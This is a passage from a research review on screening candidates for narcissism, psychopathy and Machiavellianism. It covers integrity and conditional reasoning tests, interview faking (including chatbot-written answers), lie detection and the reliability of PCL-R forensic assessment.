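Early results for conditional reasoning tests of aggression were stronger than later ones. *A Conditional Reasoning Measure for Aggression* (James, McIntyre and colleagues, 2005) reported an average validity of .44 across 11 studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning Tests of Aggression* (Berry, Sackett and Tobares, 2010) more than doubled the total sample and found a validity of .16 for misconduct at work, and only .10 for the version on sale. Leaving out studies of rare yes-or-no outcomes, which tend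 to produce low correlations, raised the estimates to between .24 and .26. Using James and colleagues' own decisions about how to classify the data hardly changed the results.

Hiding the purpose of a conditional reasoning test does seem to make it harder to fake. In *Measurement issues associated with conditional reasoning tests* (2007), LeBreton, Barksdale and colleagues found that people could not readily fake the test when they did not know its purpose. Average scores were also similar among students, applicants and current employees. Scores shifted when the researchers revealed the purpose.

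In *Not Aggressive or Just Faking It?*, Wiita, Meyer and colleagues (2020) added questions meant to catch people with inside information. Even after the researchers fully explained how these questions worked, participants were worse than chance at picking them out. This result is promising, but a test with a validity of .10 is of little use to an employer even if nobody fakes it.

The aggression test may also measure the wrong motive, since an ambitious deceiver need not think that other people are hostile. LeBreton mentions a version for power and leadership, and discloses that he part-owns the company that holds the rights to both tests. Penn State's *James M. LeBreton* page lists a 2021 paper on measuring the power motive this way, and the paper's title describes its findings as preliminary.

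### Integrity tests and dark traits

Connelly, Lilienfeld and Schmeelk (2006), in *Integrity Tests and Morality*, gave three integrity tests and the short Psychopathic Personality Inventory to 125 students. The table shows some of the correlations, with signs set so that a positive number means people higher in the trait did worse on the integrity test.

| Psychopathic trait | Stanton Survey (overt) | SAFE-R (overt) | Personnel Reaction Blank, revised (personality-based) |
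|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | .49 | .48 | .39 |
| Ruthless manipulation and self-centredness | .57 | .39 | .43 |
| Blaming others | .35 | .25 | .50 |
| Impulsive disregard for norms | .30 | .27 | .47 |
| Cold-heartedness | .10 | .11 | −.07 |
| Charm and social influence | .09 | .17 | −.11 |
| Calm under pressure | .04 | .07 | −.22 |

Integrity tests evidently measure something related to psychopathy, and they correlate with manipulation more strongly than one might expect of tests about theft. This might be partly because Machiavellians have a low opinion of human nature and the Stanton Survey asks how common theft is. But the correlations with callousness and charm were too small to be statistically significant, and calmer students did slightly better on the personality-based test. The callousness scale was short and unreliable, but correcting for that would raise its correlation with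 the Stanton Survey only from .10 to about .14.

These students had no job at stake. Someone who admits on one questionnaire to manipulating people would probably admit to dishonest attitudes on another, but a candidate who wanted to pass could hide both. Connelly and colleagues also found little connection between integrity scores and skill at moral reasoning, so a person who fails an integrity test may still be able to explain why stealing is wrong.

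Honesty-humility, the HEXACO trait that covers sincerity, fairness and modesty, is closer to the opposite of the dark traits than conscientiousness is, since a diligent, punctual employee can still be ruthless. According to Sackett, integrity tests correlate with conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, but also predict misconduct beyond what those three traits explain. Honesty-humility might account for some of this additional prediction, especially in overt tests, whose questions cover similar attitudes. But applicants would still have an incentive to fake a direct measure of it, and Anglim and colleagues found that applicants score well above non-applicants on the trait.

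### Patient, ambitious candidates

One finding suggests that integrity tests might work for senior posts. Ones and colleagues had thought that validity might be lower in complex jobs, because people in them might be better at faking or at concealing misconduct. Instead, they found a corrected validity for misconduct of .68 in high-complexity jobs and .43 in low-complexity ones. However, complex jobs don't necessarily carry power. The higher figure also comes from only 21 correlations covering 2,246 people and combines self-reported misconduct with other measures, and Ones and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from it.

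Most of their evidence came from service industries, especially shops, where the typical offences are stealing, missing work and breaking rules. Employees who get caught may be unusually careless. In the earlier example, the employer caught ten of 100 thieves, four of whom the test had flagged. Suppose the test had instead flagged eight of those ten, because it is good at spotting impulsive people and impulsive thieves get caught more often. The correlation with recorded theft would rise from .05 to .15, the same as Van Iddekinge and colleagues' corrected figure for employee records. Yet the test would have flagged only 32 of the 90 thieves who escaped.

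A poor score is still worth following up, particularly on an overt test, since it may reflect a manipulative attitude that the candidate failed to hide. A good score is much less informative about someone who plans ahead. It may even correctly predict that the candidate won't steal, because someone who hopes to run the company has little reason to risk that chance over a petty theft. These studies mostly measured theft, absence, discipline and job performance, so they provide little evidence of what such a person would do with power.

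## Do narcissists and psychopaths make better first impressions?

Narcissists tend to make better first impressions, including in job interviews, but the advantage seems to be modest and usually fades as people get to know them. Psychopathy brings a weaker advantage, if any, and there is little evidence about Machiavellianism. First impressions matter for screening because an employer who distrusts questionnaires will probably rely more on interviews, where charm helps candidates.

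### Narcissists in job interviews

People who fake a questionnaire to get a job often raise their narcissism scores. Paulhus, Westlake and colleagues (2013), in *Self-presentation style in job interviews*, tested whether narcissistic behaviour helps. In their first study, they filmed 72 people playing job applicants. Some expected an expert interviewer and the rest a non-expert. An expert is more likely to notice exaggeration, so applicants who expect one have a reason to be modest.

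People low in narcissism tended to promote themselves less when they expected an expert, but narcissists tended to promote themselves more. Peter Harms, one of the researchers, says in Open's *Narcissism pays* that narcissists "double down" when they feel challenged. An employer who brings in a more knowledgeable interviewer to discourage boasting may therefore get more of it from narcissists. This was one small study, though, and the applicants were not competing for a real job.

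In the second study, 222 raters watched videos of applicants who were high or low in narcissism and of European or East Asian heritage. Narcissists of European heritage received the best evaluations. Paulhus and colleagues analysed the applicants' behaviour and traced the narcissists' advantage mainly to frequent self-praise. According to UBC Psychology's *Job interviews reward narcissists, punish applicants from modest cultures*, narcissists also tended to make eye contact, joke and ask the interviewer more questions. The applicants were equally qualified, so the raters favoured narcissists for how they presented themselves.

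Applicants of Japanese, Chinese and Korean heritage were less likely to receive a "definitely hire" rating. UBC Psychology attributes this to their lower levels of narcissism, and Paulhus calls it an indirect cultural bias. Narcissism is probably only part of the explanation. The behaviour analysis linked the advantage of European-heritage applicants to active ingratiation, such as smiling and complimenting people, and in the first study ingratiation was unrelated to narcissism. An interviewer who learned to discount boasting might still mark down candidates who show friendliness more quietly.

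Comparing high scorers with low scorers makes an advantage easier to detect, but it can make the trait look more important than it is in an ordinary pool of candidates, most of whom score in between. Suppose narcissism correlates at .20 with interview ratings. The most narcissistic tenth of candidates would be rated, on average, about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the least narcissistic tenth. Yet narcissism would explain only 4% of the variance in ratings across the whole pool.

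The organisational researcher Christian Enger Gimsø studied real admission interviews and also found that more narcissistic candidates did better and were more likely to be admitted, Medical News Today reports. The pattern was consistent over time and across groups of candidates, but Gimsø emphasises that the correlations were not very strong.

### What strangers respond to

Back, Schmukle and Egloff (2010) looked for the behaviour that makes narcissists appealing to people who have only just met them. Scientific American's *Why Do Narcissists Lose Popularity Over Time?* lists the four kinds of cue that they identified:

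| What strangers notice | What it suggests to them |
|---|---|
| Flashy, neat clothes | Attractiveness |
| Self-assured behaviour and movements | Competence |
| Charming glances and facial expressions | Warmth |
| Witty remarks | Humour |

People value these four qualities in almost anyone, so it makes sense that they like someone who seems to have them. But none of the cues is good evidence of how a person treats people they don't need to impress.

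*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) describes the realistic accuracy model, a theory that people can judge a trait accurately only if it produces relevant behaviour that they can see and interpret correctly. Extraversion meets these conditions easily and is one of the traits that people judge most accurately. Callousness probably does not meet them, because a polite half-hour conversation offers few chances to be cruel. Scientific American describes research in which people also did not notice neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions) at first acquaintance, because it showed only under stress. Vulnerable narcissism, the insecure form, also tends to go unnoticed at first.

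Strangers may therefore judge visible traits quite accurately. A narcissist who seems confident and outgoing often is, but it is a mistake to infer from this that the person is also capable or kind.

It is less clear whether strangers respond to narcissism itself or to the extraversion that often accompanies it. On the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, people choose between statements such as "I like to be the center of attention" and "I prefer to blend in with the crowd". A sociable person with no sense of superiority might choose the first. If extraversion fully explained narcissists' charm, that charm would be weak evidence of their darker traits, and rejecting charming candidates would mostly mean rejecting extraverts.

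However, Back and colleagues found that exploitativeness and entitlement were the part of narcissism most strongly linked to popularity at first acquaintance and most closely tied to all four cues. People high in these traits were the most likely to dislike everyone else in the group, even though the group liked them best. This is more worrying for employers because these traits involve a willingness to use other people, not just a love of attention.

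### How the impression fades

Paulhus (1998) followed groups of strangers who met for a 20-minute discussion each week for seven weeks. Members rated each other after the first and last meetings. At first they tended to describe narcissists as confident, entertaining and intelligent. By the end they were more likely to call the same people arrogant, boastful and hostile.

*Behavioral processes underlying the decline of narcissists' popularity over time* (2015) investigated why narcissists become less popular as people get to know them, and distinguished two sides of narcissism. Admiration, the assertive side, involves seeking praise by showing off. Rivalry, the hostile side, involves protecting a grand self-image by putting other people down. The 311 students in the study introduced themselves, then worked in teams, and finally played a game in which they discussed each other's personalities.

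In one study, the link between narcissism and popularity became steadily more negative over three weeks. The admiration side of narcissism accounted for the narcissists' early popularity. They became less popular as they showed less of this side and more rivalry, and by the end their peers saw them as untrustworthy. But the tasks also became more personal over the weeks, so the study can't fully separate the effects of time and situation. Teamwork and frank feedback might bring out rivalry sooner than ordinary conversation. If so, an employer might learn more from one demanding group exercise than from several pleasant interviews.

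Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pooled research on self-enhancement, the habit of seeing oneself too positively. Strangers valued self-enhancers more highly than they valued other people, but long-time acquaintances did not. The advantage only disappeared, whereas in Paulhus's discussion groups it became a disadvantage.

Narcissists may not have much of an advantage in everyday life even at the start. *A Longitudinal Field Investigation of Narcissism and Popularity Over Time* (Leckelt, Geukes and colleagues, 2019) followed university students in Germany as they formed relationships outside the laboratory, and found that narcissism was unrelated to popularity overall. *Narcissists eventually figure out they are not especially socially valued* (Mannion, 2015) describes research by Erika Carlson and Nicole Lawless DesJardins in which narcissists gained status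 and then lost it, but were never more popular than others. Status probably matters more than popularity for promotion, since people sometimes choose a leader they don't especially like.

A job interview, however, is much more like a laboratory meeting of strangers than a term at university. Candidates have a short time to impress people they don't know, and the interviewers decide before the impression has had time to fade. Scientific American reports that narcissists understand fairly well how other people's first impressions of them deteriorate. A narcissist could therefore avoid many of the consequences by changing jobs often and starting again with strangers.

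### Who becomes a leader

Leadership researchers distinguish between emergence and effectiveness. Emergence is the extent to which other people see someone as a leader, usually without knowing much about that person's performance. Effectiveness is how well someone leads a group towards its goals. Grijalva and colleagues combined earlier studies of each and found that narcissists were more likely to emerge as leaders but, on average, were neither better nor worse at leading. Narcissists rated their own leadership more highly than other people did, but supervisors, subordinates and peers did not rate narcissists as more effective than other leaders.

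The average correlation between narcissism and leader effectiveness is near zero, but Grijalva and colleagues found that leaders with moderate narcissism were the most effective, and those with very low or very high levels were less so. Because some narcissism can be useful in a leader, a board would gain little by simply choosing the least narcissistic candidate. This also makes it harder for a board to know when a confident candidate has too much.

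The link with leadership emergence disappeared once the researchers controlled for extraversion. This doesn't necessarily contradict Back and colleagues' finding about exploitativeness and entitlement, because the two analyses looked at different outcomes. Being talkative and assertive may be enough to make a group treat someone as its leader, but getting strangers to like you may also take some calculated charm.

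Experience in judging people doesn't seem to remove the effect. In one of the studies that Grijalva and colleagues describe, independent experts with at least 20 hours of training as raters assessed managers in a group discussion with no appointed leader. The experts still picked out the narcissists as leaders. They may have been right that the narcissists led the discussion. But narcissists tend to emerge as leaders in such groups regardless of how well they perform the group's task, so leading a discussion is weak evidence of competence.

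Supervisors see more of a person than an interviewer does, but their ratings of narcissists are mixed. In one study, they rated narcissists higher on transformational leadership (inspiring followers and winning their commitment). In another, they rated narcissists poorly on dealing with people and about the same as others on the task-related parts of leadership. A supervisor who looks mainly at results and presentation might therefore miss a problem that subordinates experience every day.

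### Do psychopaths and Machiavellians have the same advantage?

There is much less evidence that psychopaths impress strangers than that narcissists do, despite psychopaths' reputation for superficial charm. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) analysed 92 existing datasets on psychopathy and leadership and found only weak correlations overall, according to Medical News Today. Their results, which Medical Brief reproduces, differed between men and women. The table compares these results with those for narcissism.

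| Trait | Emerging as a leader | Effectiveness as a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | Positive | None on average, as rated by others |
| Psychopathy in men | Weakly positive | Weakly positive |
| Psychopathy in women | Almost none | Negative |

Men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and to be judged effective, but they scored lower on transformational leadership. Women with the same tendencies had neither advantage. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms suggest that people penalise women for behaviour they accept from men. If so, whether psychopathic traits help a candidate would depend on observers' expectations as well as the candidate's behaviour.

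A correlation of .10 between psychopathy and leadership would put only about 53% of men with above-average psychopathy in the half of the group that people see as more leaderlike. Landay and colleagues conclude that concern about psychopathic leaders "may be overblown", but in the SPSP article Landay and Harms also warn that organisations are failing to screen out psychopathic men when they choose leaders. Both points can be true, because if selection worked well, psychopathic men would be clearly less likely than others to become leaders, and a correlation slightly above zero means that they are not less likely.

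These correlations are also weak evidence about charm, because people can become leaders in other ways. A psychopathic man might rise by taking risks or intimidating rivals, without impressing anyone in an interview. There is even less evidence about Machiavellianism. The interview experiments by Paulhus and colleagues and the research by Back and colleagues were about narcissism, and it would be a mistake to extend their results to a trait that involves more caution and less display.

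Psychopaths and Machiavellians might charm people partly by reading them well and adapting to what they want. Chung (2017), in *The Dark Triad*, tested a related skill by asking people who had completed dark triad questionnaires to watch four video clips of pairs of people interacting and judge their personalities, emotions and vulnerability. People high in dark traits generally saw everyone as vulnerable. They seem to have had a low opinion of people in general and no special skill at spotting the easiest victim. This fits the finding by Song and colleagues that psychopathic people tend to be worse at working out what others think and feel. However, Chung's participants judged strangers on a screen, and they might have done better if they could have talked to them, watched their reactions and tried again.

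An observer's personality may matter too. In a second study, Chung asked people to respond to written descriptions of dark triad behaviour. Those more vulnerable to exploitation judged the behaviour less harshly. They tended to be agreeable and anxious, and less extraverted and conscientious than others. People may react differently when charmed in person, but the result is a reason not to leave a hiring decision to a single interviewer, who might be unusually forgiving.

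### How a small advantage can add up

A modest advantage at one interview matters more if candidates have to pass several. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are highly narcissistic, and interviewers choose 15 of those 100 and 85 of the other 900. Narcissists make up 10% of the candidates and 15% of those chosen. If candidates had to pass three such rounds to reach a senior post, with the same chances and new interviewers who didn't know them each time, narcissists would make up about 31% of those who got through.

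Narcissists probably have less of an advantage in real careers than in this example, because the people who decide on a promotion have often worked with the candidate for years. The example best fits someone who moves between employers and gets each job mainly by interviewing well.

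## Can a structured interview see through a candidate who lies?

A structured interview reduces charm's influence on who gets hired, but an employer can't use it to tell whether a candidate's answers are true. Candidates can raise their ratings considerably by faking, and interviewers rarely notice. Most measures that researchers have tried against lying had little or no effect.

### What structure means

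In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions, and the interviewer scores each answer against written descriptions of good and bad ones. Often a second person scores the answers too. An unstructured interview has no fixed list of questions, and the interviewer forms an overall impression of the candidate.

Buehl, Melchers and colleagues, in *Tell me sweet little lies*, used an interview of this kind to predict how well psychology students do at university. They collected examples of behaviour that matters for academic success, such as teamwork and persistence, and turned them into a 20-question interview. Two trained raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 before the next question, and afterwards discussed any answer on which their scores differed by two points or more.

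Structured interviews mostly use past-behaviour questions, such as "Tell me about a time you disagreed with your manager", and hypothetical questions, such as "What would you do if your manager asked you to hide a mistake?" Answers to past-behaviour questions ought to be harder to fake, because other people may remember the events.

The evidence on whether the type of question affects faking is mixed. *Thou Shalt not Lie!*, a paper on ways to prevent faking in interviews, describes a study by Levashina and Campion in which hypothetical questions produced more faking, mainly mild exaggeration and flattery. But when Bourdage and colleagues surveyed recent applicants, those who had faced hypothetical questions reported less exaggeration, invention and concealment than those who had not. Past-behaviour questions made no difference. The survey compared different interviews for different jobs,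 so something other than the questions could explain its results.

Structure should reduce the influence of charm, including the self-praise that makes narcissists appealing to raters, because a confident manner earns no points by itself. Buehl and colleagues cite a supporting meta-analysis, in which impression management improved ratings less in structured interviews than in unstructured ones. In *To Fake or Not to Fake*, Law, Bourdage and O'Neill (2016) write that it still improves ratings somewhat in structured interviews, and that some elements of structure may create extra opportunities to fake.

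A scoring guide doesn't detect fabrication, because a good story earns a high score whether or not it is true. Suppose an interviewer asks two candidates how they settled a conflict at work. One truthfully describes a dispute they only half resolved and scores 3, while the other invents a dispute they resolved perfectly and scores 5. A second rater using the same guide would probably agree with both scores.

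### Who fakes

*Thou Shalt not Lie!* reports that Weiss and Feldman found that 81% of interviewees told at least one lie, with an average of about two per interview. Lying in an interview is therefore far too common to identify a dangerous candidate.

People high in dark traits report using more deceptive tactics in interviews. Researchers followed 80 business students at a Canadian university through 448 real interviews for three-month job placements. The students rated their own dark traits beforehand on the Dirty Dozen questionnaire. After each interview, they reported in confidence how much they had used various tactics, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a very great extent). The table shows the average use of each deceptive tactic and its correlation with each trait.

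| Deceptive tactic | Average use | Machiavellianism (*r*) | Narcissism (*r*) | Psychopathy (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating skills, experience or fit | 2.04 | .43 | .26 | .37 |
| Inventing or borrowing experience | 1.38 | .31 | .23 | .30 |
| Insincere flattery or agreement | 2.99 | .17 | .17 | .09 |
| Hiding unfavourable facts | 1.54 | .26 | .23 | .15 |

With only 80 students, correlations below about .20 could easily be due to chance. Dark traits were most clearly linked to exaggeration and invention, which mislead an employer about what a candidate can do. The traits were almost unrelated to honest tactics, such as making sure the interviewer knew about real skills, so students high in them weren't just trying harder to impress in general.

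Students higher in psychopathy also varied their exaggeration, invention and concealment more from one interview to the next (*r* = .22 for each), which could mean that they adapted to each interviewer. People who rarely use a tactic can't vary it much, so the researchers also measured variation relative to average use. By that measure, only the link with concealment remained significant (.24).

The main weakness is that the same students reported both their traits and their lies, so differences in candour may have inflated the correlations, as with self-reported misconduct in the integrity test research.

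*An Investigation of Situational and Dispositional Antecedents of Faking Intentions* (Bill, Melchers and colleagues, 2020) compared how personality and the situation affect people's intentions to fake. In three experiments, people imagined applying for a job or a degree course and said how much they would fake in the interview. The researchers varied how strong the competition was and whether the organisation said it would check answers with referees.

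Personality explained 22% to 26% of the differences in people's intentions to fake, and the two features of the situation added only 1 to 3 percentage points. Only the third experiment, with 711 people, measured dark traits. Intentions to fake correlated at .42 with Machiavellianism, .29 with narcissism and .21 with psychopathy. When the researchers analyzed these traits together with honesty-humility, only honesty-humility and Machiavellianism still predicted intentions to fake. Psychopathy may matter more than this suggests, because its scale had just three items and people's answers to them were not closely correlated.

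The situation probably matters more in real life than in these experiments. Participants read that 700 people wanted 70 places, but they didn't need a place themselves and couldn't get caught.

### What faking achieves

Buehl and colleagues interviewed 111 students twice, once honestly and once as applicants, in random order and at least ten days apart. For the honest interview, the students wore everyday clothes and talked to a master's student in a departmental kitchen. For the applicant interview, they dressed formally and met a member of staff in a conference room. The researchers asked them to present themselves as well as possible in this interview, as if applying for an attractive master's course, and promised €50 to each of the top 5%.

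The average rating rose from 3.20 in the honest interviews to 3.62 in the applicant interviews (*d* of about 1.5). The average applicant rating was higher than about 90% of the honest ratings would be. Not all of the improvement came from lying, because the instructions also encouraged students to describe their real strengths better. The interviewer in the applicant interviews also nodded and encouraged students more than the one in the honest interviews, but the difference in ratings remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Of two earlier experiments that Buehl and colleagues describe, one found a smaller gain (*d* = 0.54) and the other found none.

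Faking made the interview better at predicting some outcomes and worse at predicting others. The table shows how strongly the ratings correlated with three outcomes.

| Outcome | Honest interview (*r*) | Applicant interview (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | .15 | .34 |
| Academic performance, rated by fellow students | .01 | .24 |
| Helpfulness at university, self-rated | .51 | .13 |

Buehl and colleagues explain the first two results by the mental effort that faking requires. A candidate has a few seconds to work out what a question measures and think of an answer that fits. People who do this well tend to be intelligent, which also helps them get good grades. Students with higher cognitive ability did improve their ratings more, but the correlation was only .18. Buehl and Melchers (2017), in *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior*, found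 no evidence that cognitive ability or social skills made faking more successful, so the explanation remains uncertain.

Helpfulness depends more on character. When nothing was at stake, students differed in how cooperative they sounded, and personality explained 20% of the differences in their ratings. It explained only 5% in the applicant interviews, where nearly everyone tried to give the answers of an ideal candidate.

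Faking seems to remove the information about character that an employer needs when screening for dark traits. With a correlation of .51, about 67% of students with above-average ratings would be in the more helpful half of the group, compared with 54% with a correlation of .13. However, the students rated their own helpfulness, and the researchers did not measure misconduct or the dark triad, so the loss could be larger or smaller for the outcomes that matter to such an employer.

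*A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* (Melchers, Roulin and Buehl, 2020) likewise concludes that faking does not consistently reduce validity. But faking may itself be a warning sign about a candidate. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* cites research by Henle and colleagues in which people who reported more faking in interviews also reported much more misconduct at work. An interviewer would have to notice the faking to use it as a warning sign.

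### How well interviewers detect lies

Most people are poor at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled experiments in which people judged, without special equipment, whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements. If 200 of 1,000 interview answers were lies, an interviewer with the same accuracy would suspect 94 of the lies and 312 of the true answers, so more than three-quarters of the suspected answers would be true.

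Professional experience doesn't seem to help interviewers spot deception. *Honest And Deceptive Impression Management In The Employment Interview* reports five experiments in which 246 professional and 270 novice interviewers tried to identify applicants' tactics on video. They often failed, especially when the tactics were deceptive, and more experienced interviewers did no better.

*Thou Shalt not Lie!* reports that interviewers detected only 12% to 18% of faking tactics. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 54% for lie detection in general, because noticing a particular tactic during a conversation is harder than deciding whether a statement is true or false. But a psychopathic candidate doesn't need an unusual talent for lying to get past interviewers who miss more than 80% of ordinary faking.

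Interviewers who try to correct for faking may make their decisions worse. Roulin, Bangerter and Levashina (2014) studied real job interviews in *Interviewers' perceptions of impression management in employment interviews*. They found that interviewers' impressions of who was faking affected their ratings, even though those impressions were often wrong. The researchers warned that interviewers may wrongly believe they can see through applicants. An interviewer who marks down everyone who seems insincere will therefore penalise some honest candidates and miss many liars.

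Analysing the wording of answers is slightly more accurate. Roulin and Powell transcribed interview answers and coded them for 14 features that investigators use to assess witness statements, such as the amount of detail and the logical structure. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* reports that this method correctly classified up to 63% of answers as honest or faked. Roulin and Powell say the method is not ready for employers to use.

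### Warnings, follow-up questions and referees

Because interviewers can't reliably catch faking, researchers have looked for ways to discourage it. In Levashina and Campion's research, follow-up questions led to more faking, even though an invented story should be harder to sustain under questioning. The questions may give candidates another chance to embellish, or show them what the interviewer wants to hear.

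Warnings have produced conflicting results. Law and colleagues told some participants in a simulated interview that it contained questions that could measure honesty. These participants reported less of several kinds of faking and did not react badly to the warning. Telling people that honesty is right and fair had no effect, and neither did combining the detection warning with a chance to win $50 for honesty. It is odd that the warning worked only without the reward, which makes the positive result less convincing. Bill and colleagues also point out that such a warning is untrue, because interviewers can hardly detect faking.

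The experiments in *Thou Shalt not Lie!* were less encouraging. The researchers first asked 148 people what would stop them answering dishonestly. They then tested four of the most promising suggestions:

- a warning that the organisation would analyse the content of answers for signs of lying
- a warning that an algorithm would analyse body language and voice
- questions with verifiable answers
- a friendly interviewer

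None of the four reduced faking. In an experiment with 213 people who imagined a video interview, intentions to fake averaged 2.30 out of 5 without a warning, 2.31 with the warning about content and 2.28 with the warning about the algorithm. Both warnings also made the organisation seem less fair and less attractive.

The researchers then tested the two warnings in mock video interviews with 102 people, with €50 prizes for the three best candidates. Again, neither warning reduced faking. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and participants reported so little faking without a warning (1.30 out of 5) that there was little to reduce. The researchers tested verifiable questions and a friendly interviewer only in imagined interviews. Still, people evidently can't predict very well what would make them honest.

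Threatening to check claims with referees did little more. Bill and colleagues told some participants that they would have to name referees, and that the organisation would contact those referees and exclude anyone who had given false information. This lowered intentions to fake from about 2.5 to 2.25 out of 5 among 114 mostly employed adults, but it had no significant effect on average faking in the student experiment or the largest one. The threat may have added little because many people expected checks anyway. In the largest experiment, even participants who had read nothing about checks rated the likelihood of being checked slightly above the middle of the scale.

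The threat also did not weaken the link between dark traits and intentions to fake. In the coin-flip experiment by Jones and Paulhus, by contrast, Machiavellians seemed to hold back when they might get caught. But they risked a real penalty, unlike the Machiavellians in Bill and colleagues' experiment.

Bill and colleagues did not test whether contacting referees works better than threatening to, but it might, because a former manager can reveal that a candidate invented a project even if the threat did not stop the candidate from lying. However, candidates can choose referees who like them, and checks on interview answers, like checks on questionnaire answers, reveal more about conduct than character. Employers also rarely have records like the criminal files that forensic assessors use to check interview answers.

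### When a chatbot supplies the answers

A candidate who wants to fake answers in an interview can leave much of the thinking to a chatbot, which can work out what a question measures and write a suitable answer within seconds. This is easiest in a recorded video interview, where candidates answer on-screen questions with no interviewer present.

*ChatGPT, can you take my job interview?* (Canagasuriam and Lukacik, 2025) compared three groups of participants in a recorded interview. One group answered unaided, one read out ChatGPT's answers word for word, and one gave ChatGPT their CVs and adapted what it wrote. Raters scored both ChatGPT groups considerably higher than the unaided group on the content of their answers and on overall performance, even though they judged the ChatGPT groups less honest. The raters may have sensed that something was wrong, but a lower average honesty rating doesn't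 mean they could tell which individuals had used ChatGPT. Current models are stronger than the one in this experiment and would probably write more convincing answers.

If Buehl and colleagues are right that faked answers predict grades because faking takes ability, chatbots could remove that benefit.

Candidates can still rehearse with a chatbot before an in-person interview, just as they can before a supervised test. A structured interview makes rehearsal easier because everyone gets the same questions. A candidate who learns them from an earlier applicant can ask a chatbot to invent a detailed story for each, then practise telling it.

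## How do forensic assessors measure psychopathy in people who lie to them?

Forensic assessors check what offenders tell them against files on what those offenders have done. That makes their ratings harder to fake than a questionnaire, but the ratings vary with the assessor's judgement and with which side hired the assessor. The method would also be harder to use on successful people, because many of them have no criminal record to check.

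### How the Psychopathy Checklist works

The standard tool is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed. An assessor reads the offender's files, such as police, court and prison records, and conducts a long interview about school, work, family and relationships. The assessor then scores each of 20 items 0 if it does not apply to the person, 1 if it applies to some extent, and 2 if it clearly applies. Totals run from 0 to 40, and 30 is the usual cut-off for calling someone a psychopath.

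Eight items make up Factor 1, the callous, manipulative side of psychopathy: superficial charm, an inflated sense of self-worth, lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow emotions, callousness and failure to accept responsibility. Ten more make up Factor 2, the impulsive, antisocial side, which includes irresponsibility, living off other people, juvenile delinquency and committing many types of crime. The other two items, about promiscuity and short marriages, belong to neither factor.

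Lying and manipulation are both on the Checklist, so an assessor who took offenders at their word would be most wrong about those who should score highest. Suppose an offender describes a steady career, but the files show six employers sacked him within weeks. The assessor can score irresponsibility from the files and count the false story as evidence of lying. A denial that would lower someone's score on a questionnaire can therefore raise it on the Checklist.

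Interviews let assessors observe traits that files rarely record, such as charm, but they also give offenders a chance to mislead the assessor. Olver, Stockdale and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk*, cite a large meta-analysis in which Checklist scores predicted antisocial behaviour better when assessors used files alone (*d* = 0.60) than when they also held an interview (0.52). This may be because highly psychopathic people talk interviewers into giving them lower scores, but the gap is small and the two figures come from different studies. According to *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance*, file-only ratings tend to produce slightly low totals for the most psychopathic people, so some researchers use a cut-off of about 25 for these ratings.

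Assessors with less time can use the 12-item Screening Version. Its scores correlate strongly with those of the full Checklist, and most meta-analyses treat the two as interchangeable.

### How well assessors agree

Researchers measure agreement between assessors with the intraclass correlation, which counts their disagreement as error. *Predicting Institutional Violence*, a study in a Mexican prison, reports that the figure for the Checklist is about .87 in research settings. Olver and colleagues combined 15 studies of assessments in real cases and found an average of .70. The average was .83 in Canada, .67 in Europe and .65 in the United States, where every study involved proceedings to commit sex offenders for treatment after their prison sentences.

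Ismail and Looman (2018) report one of the best results in *Field Inter-Rater Reliability of the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised*. They compared two assessments of each of 178 sex offenders in Canadian federal prisons, one at intake and the other usually a couple of years later at a treatment centre. Agreement was .90, and 78% of the paired scores were within three points of each other, although the largest gap was 15 points. Assessors at both sites had the same training and usually discussed their scores with a colleague who knew the offender.

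Agreement was much worse in Canadian courts, where Edens, Cox and Smith found it was only .59 (*How reliable are Psychopathy Checklist-Revised scores in Canadian criminal trials?*). They conclude that the typical error in a court score is probably much larger than the 2.90 points given in the Checklist's manual. If scores have a standard deviation of 7.5, as they did at Ismail and Looman's treatment centre, agreement of .59 implies a typical error of about 4.8 points (7.5 × √(1 − .59)). An offender whose true score is 34 would then score below 30 about 20% of the time, compared with 8% if the error were 2.90.

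Assessors also agree less about character than about conduct. In Ismail and Looman's study, agreement was .78 for Factor 1 and .90 for Factor 2. Pathological lying was the only item below .60. Counting someone's teenage convictions takes little judgement, but two assessors can easily disagree about whether a false statement was part of a habit, a lapse of memory or an ordinary excuse.

Training helps assessors agree. In a Texas study that Olver and colleagues describe, disagreement between assessors accounted for about 32% of the variation in scores, but only 20% among assessors who had taken an authorised course. Three of the 14 assessors had no formal training. Using more than one assessor also makes scores more reliable. Ismail and Looman report that in Florida commitment cases, reliability was .60 for a single score and .75 for the average of two. However, averaging can't remove a bias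 that both assessors share.

### Which side hired the assessor

Ismail and Looman also describe research on 23 Texas commitment cases in which opposing experts scored the same offender. The experts' agreement was only .39. In eight of the cases, the state's expert gave a score of at least 30 while the defence's expert gave a lower one, and the reverse never happened.

Lawyers might have produced this pattern by choosing experts who already leaned their way, but an experiment by Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues ruled that out (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders' files on the Checklist and a second risk measure, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

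According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, each expert received $400 and spent 15 minutes with a retired lawyer who posed as a prosecutor to half of them and as a defence lawyer to the other half. The "prosecutor" stressed that offenders who reach trial are a select group with a higher risk of reoffending, while the "defence lawyer" stressed that not every sex offender is dangerous. The experts then all scored the same three main files, and only four of the experts guessed the truth.

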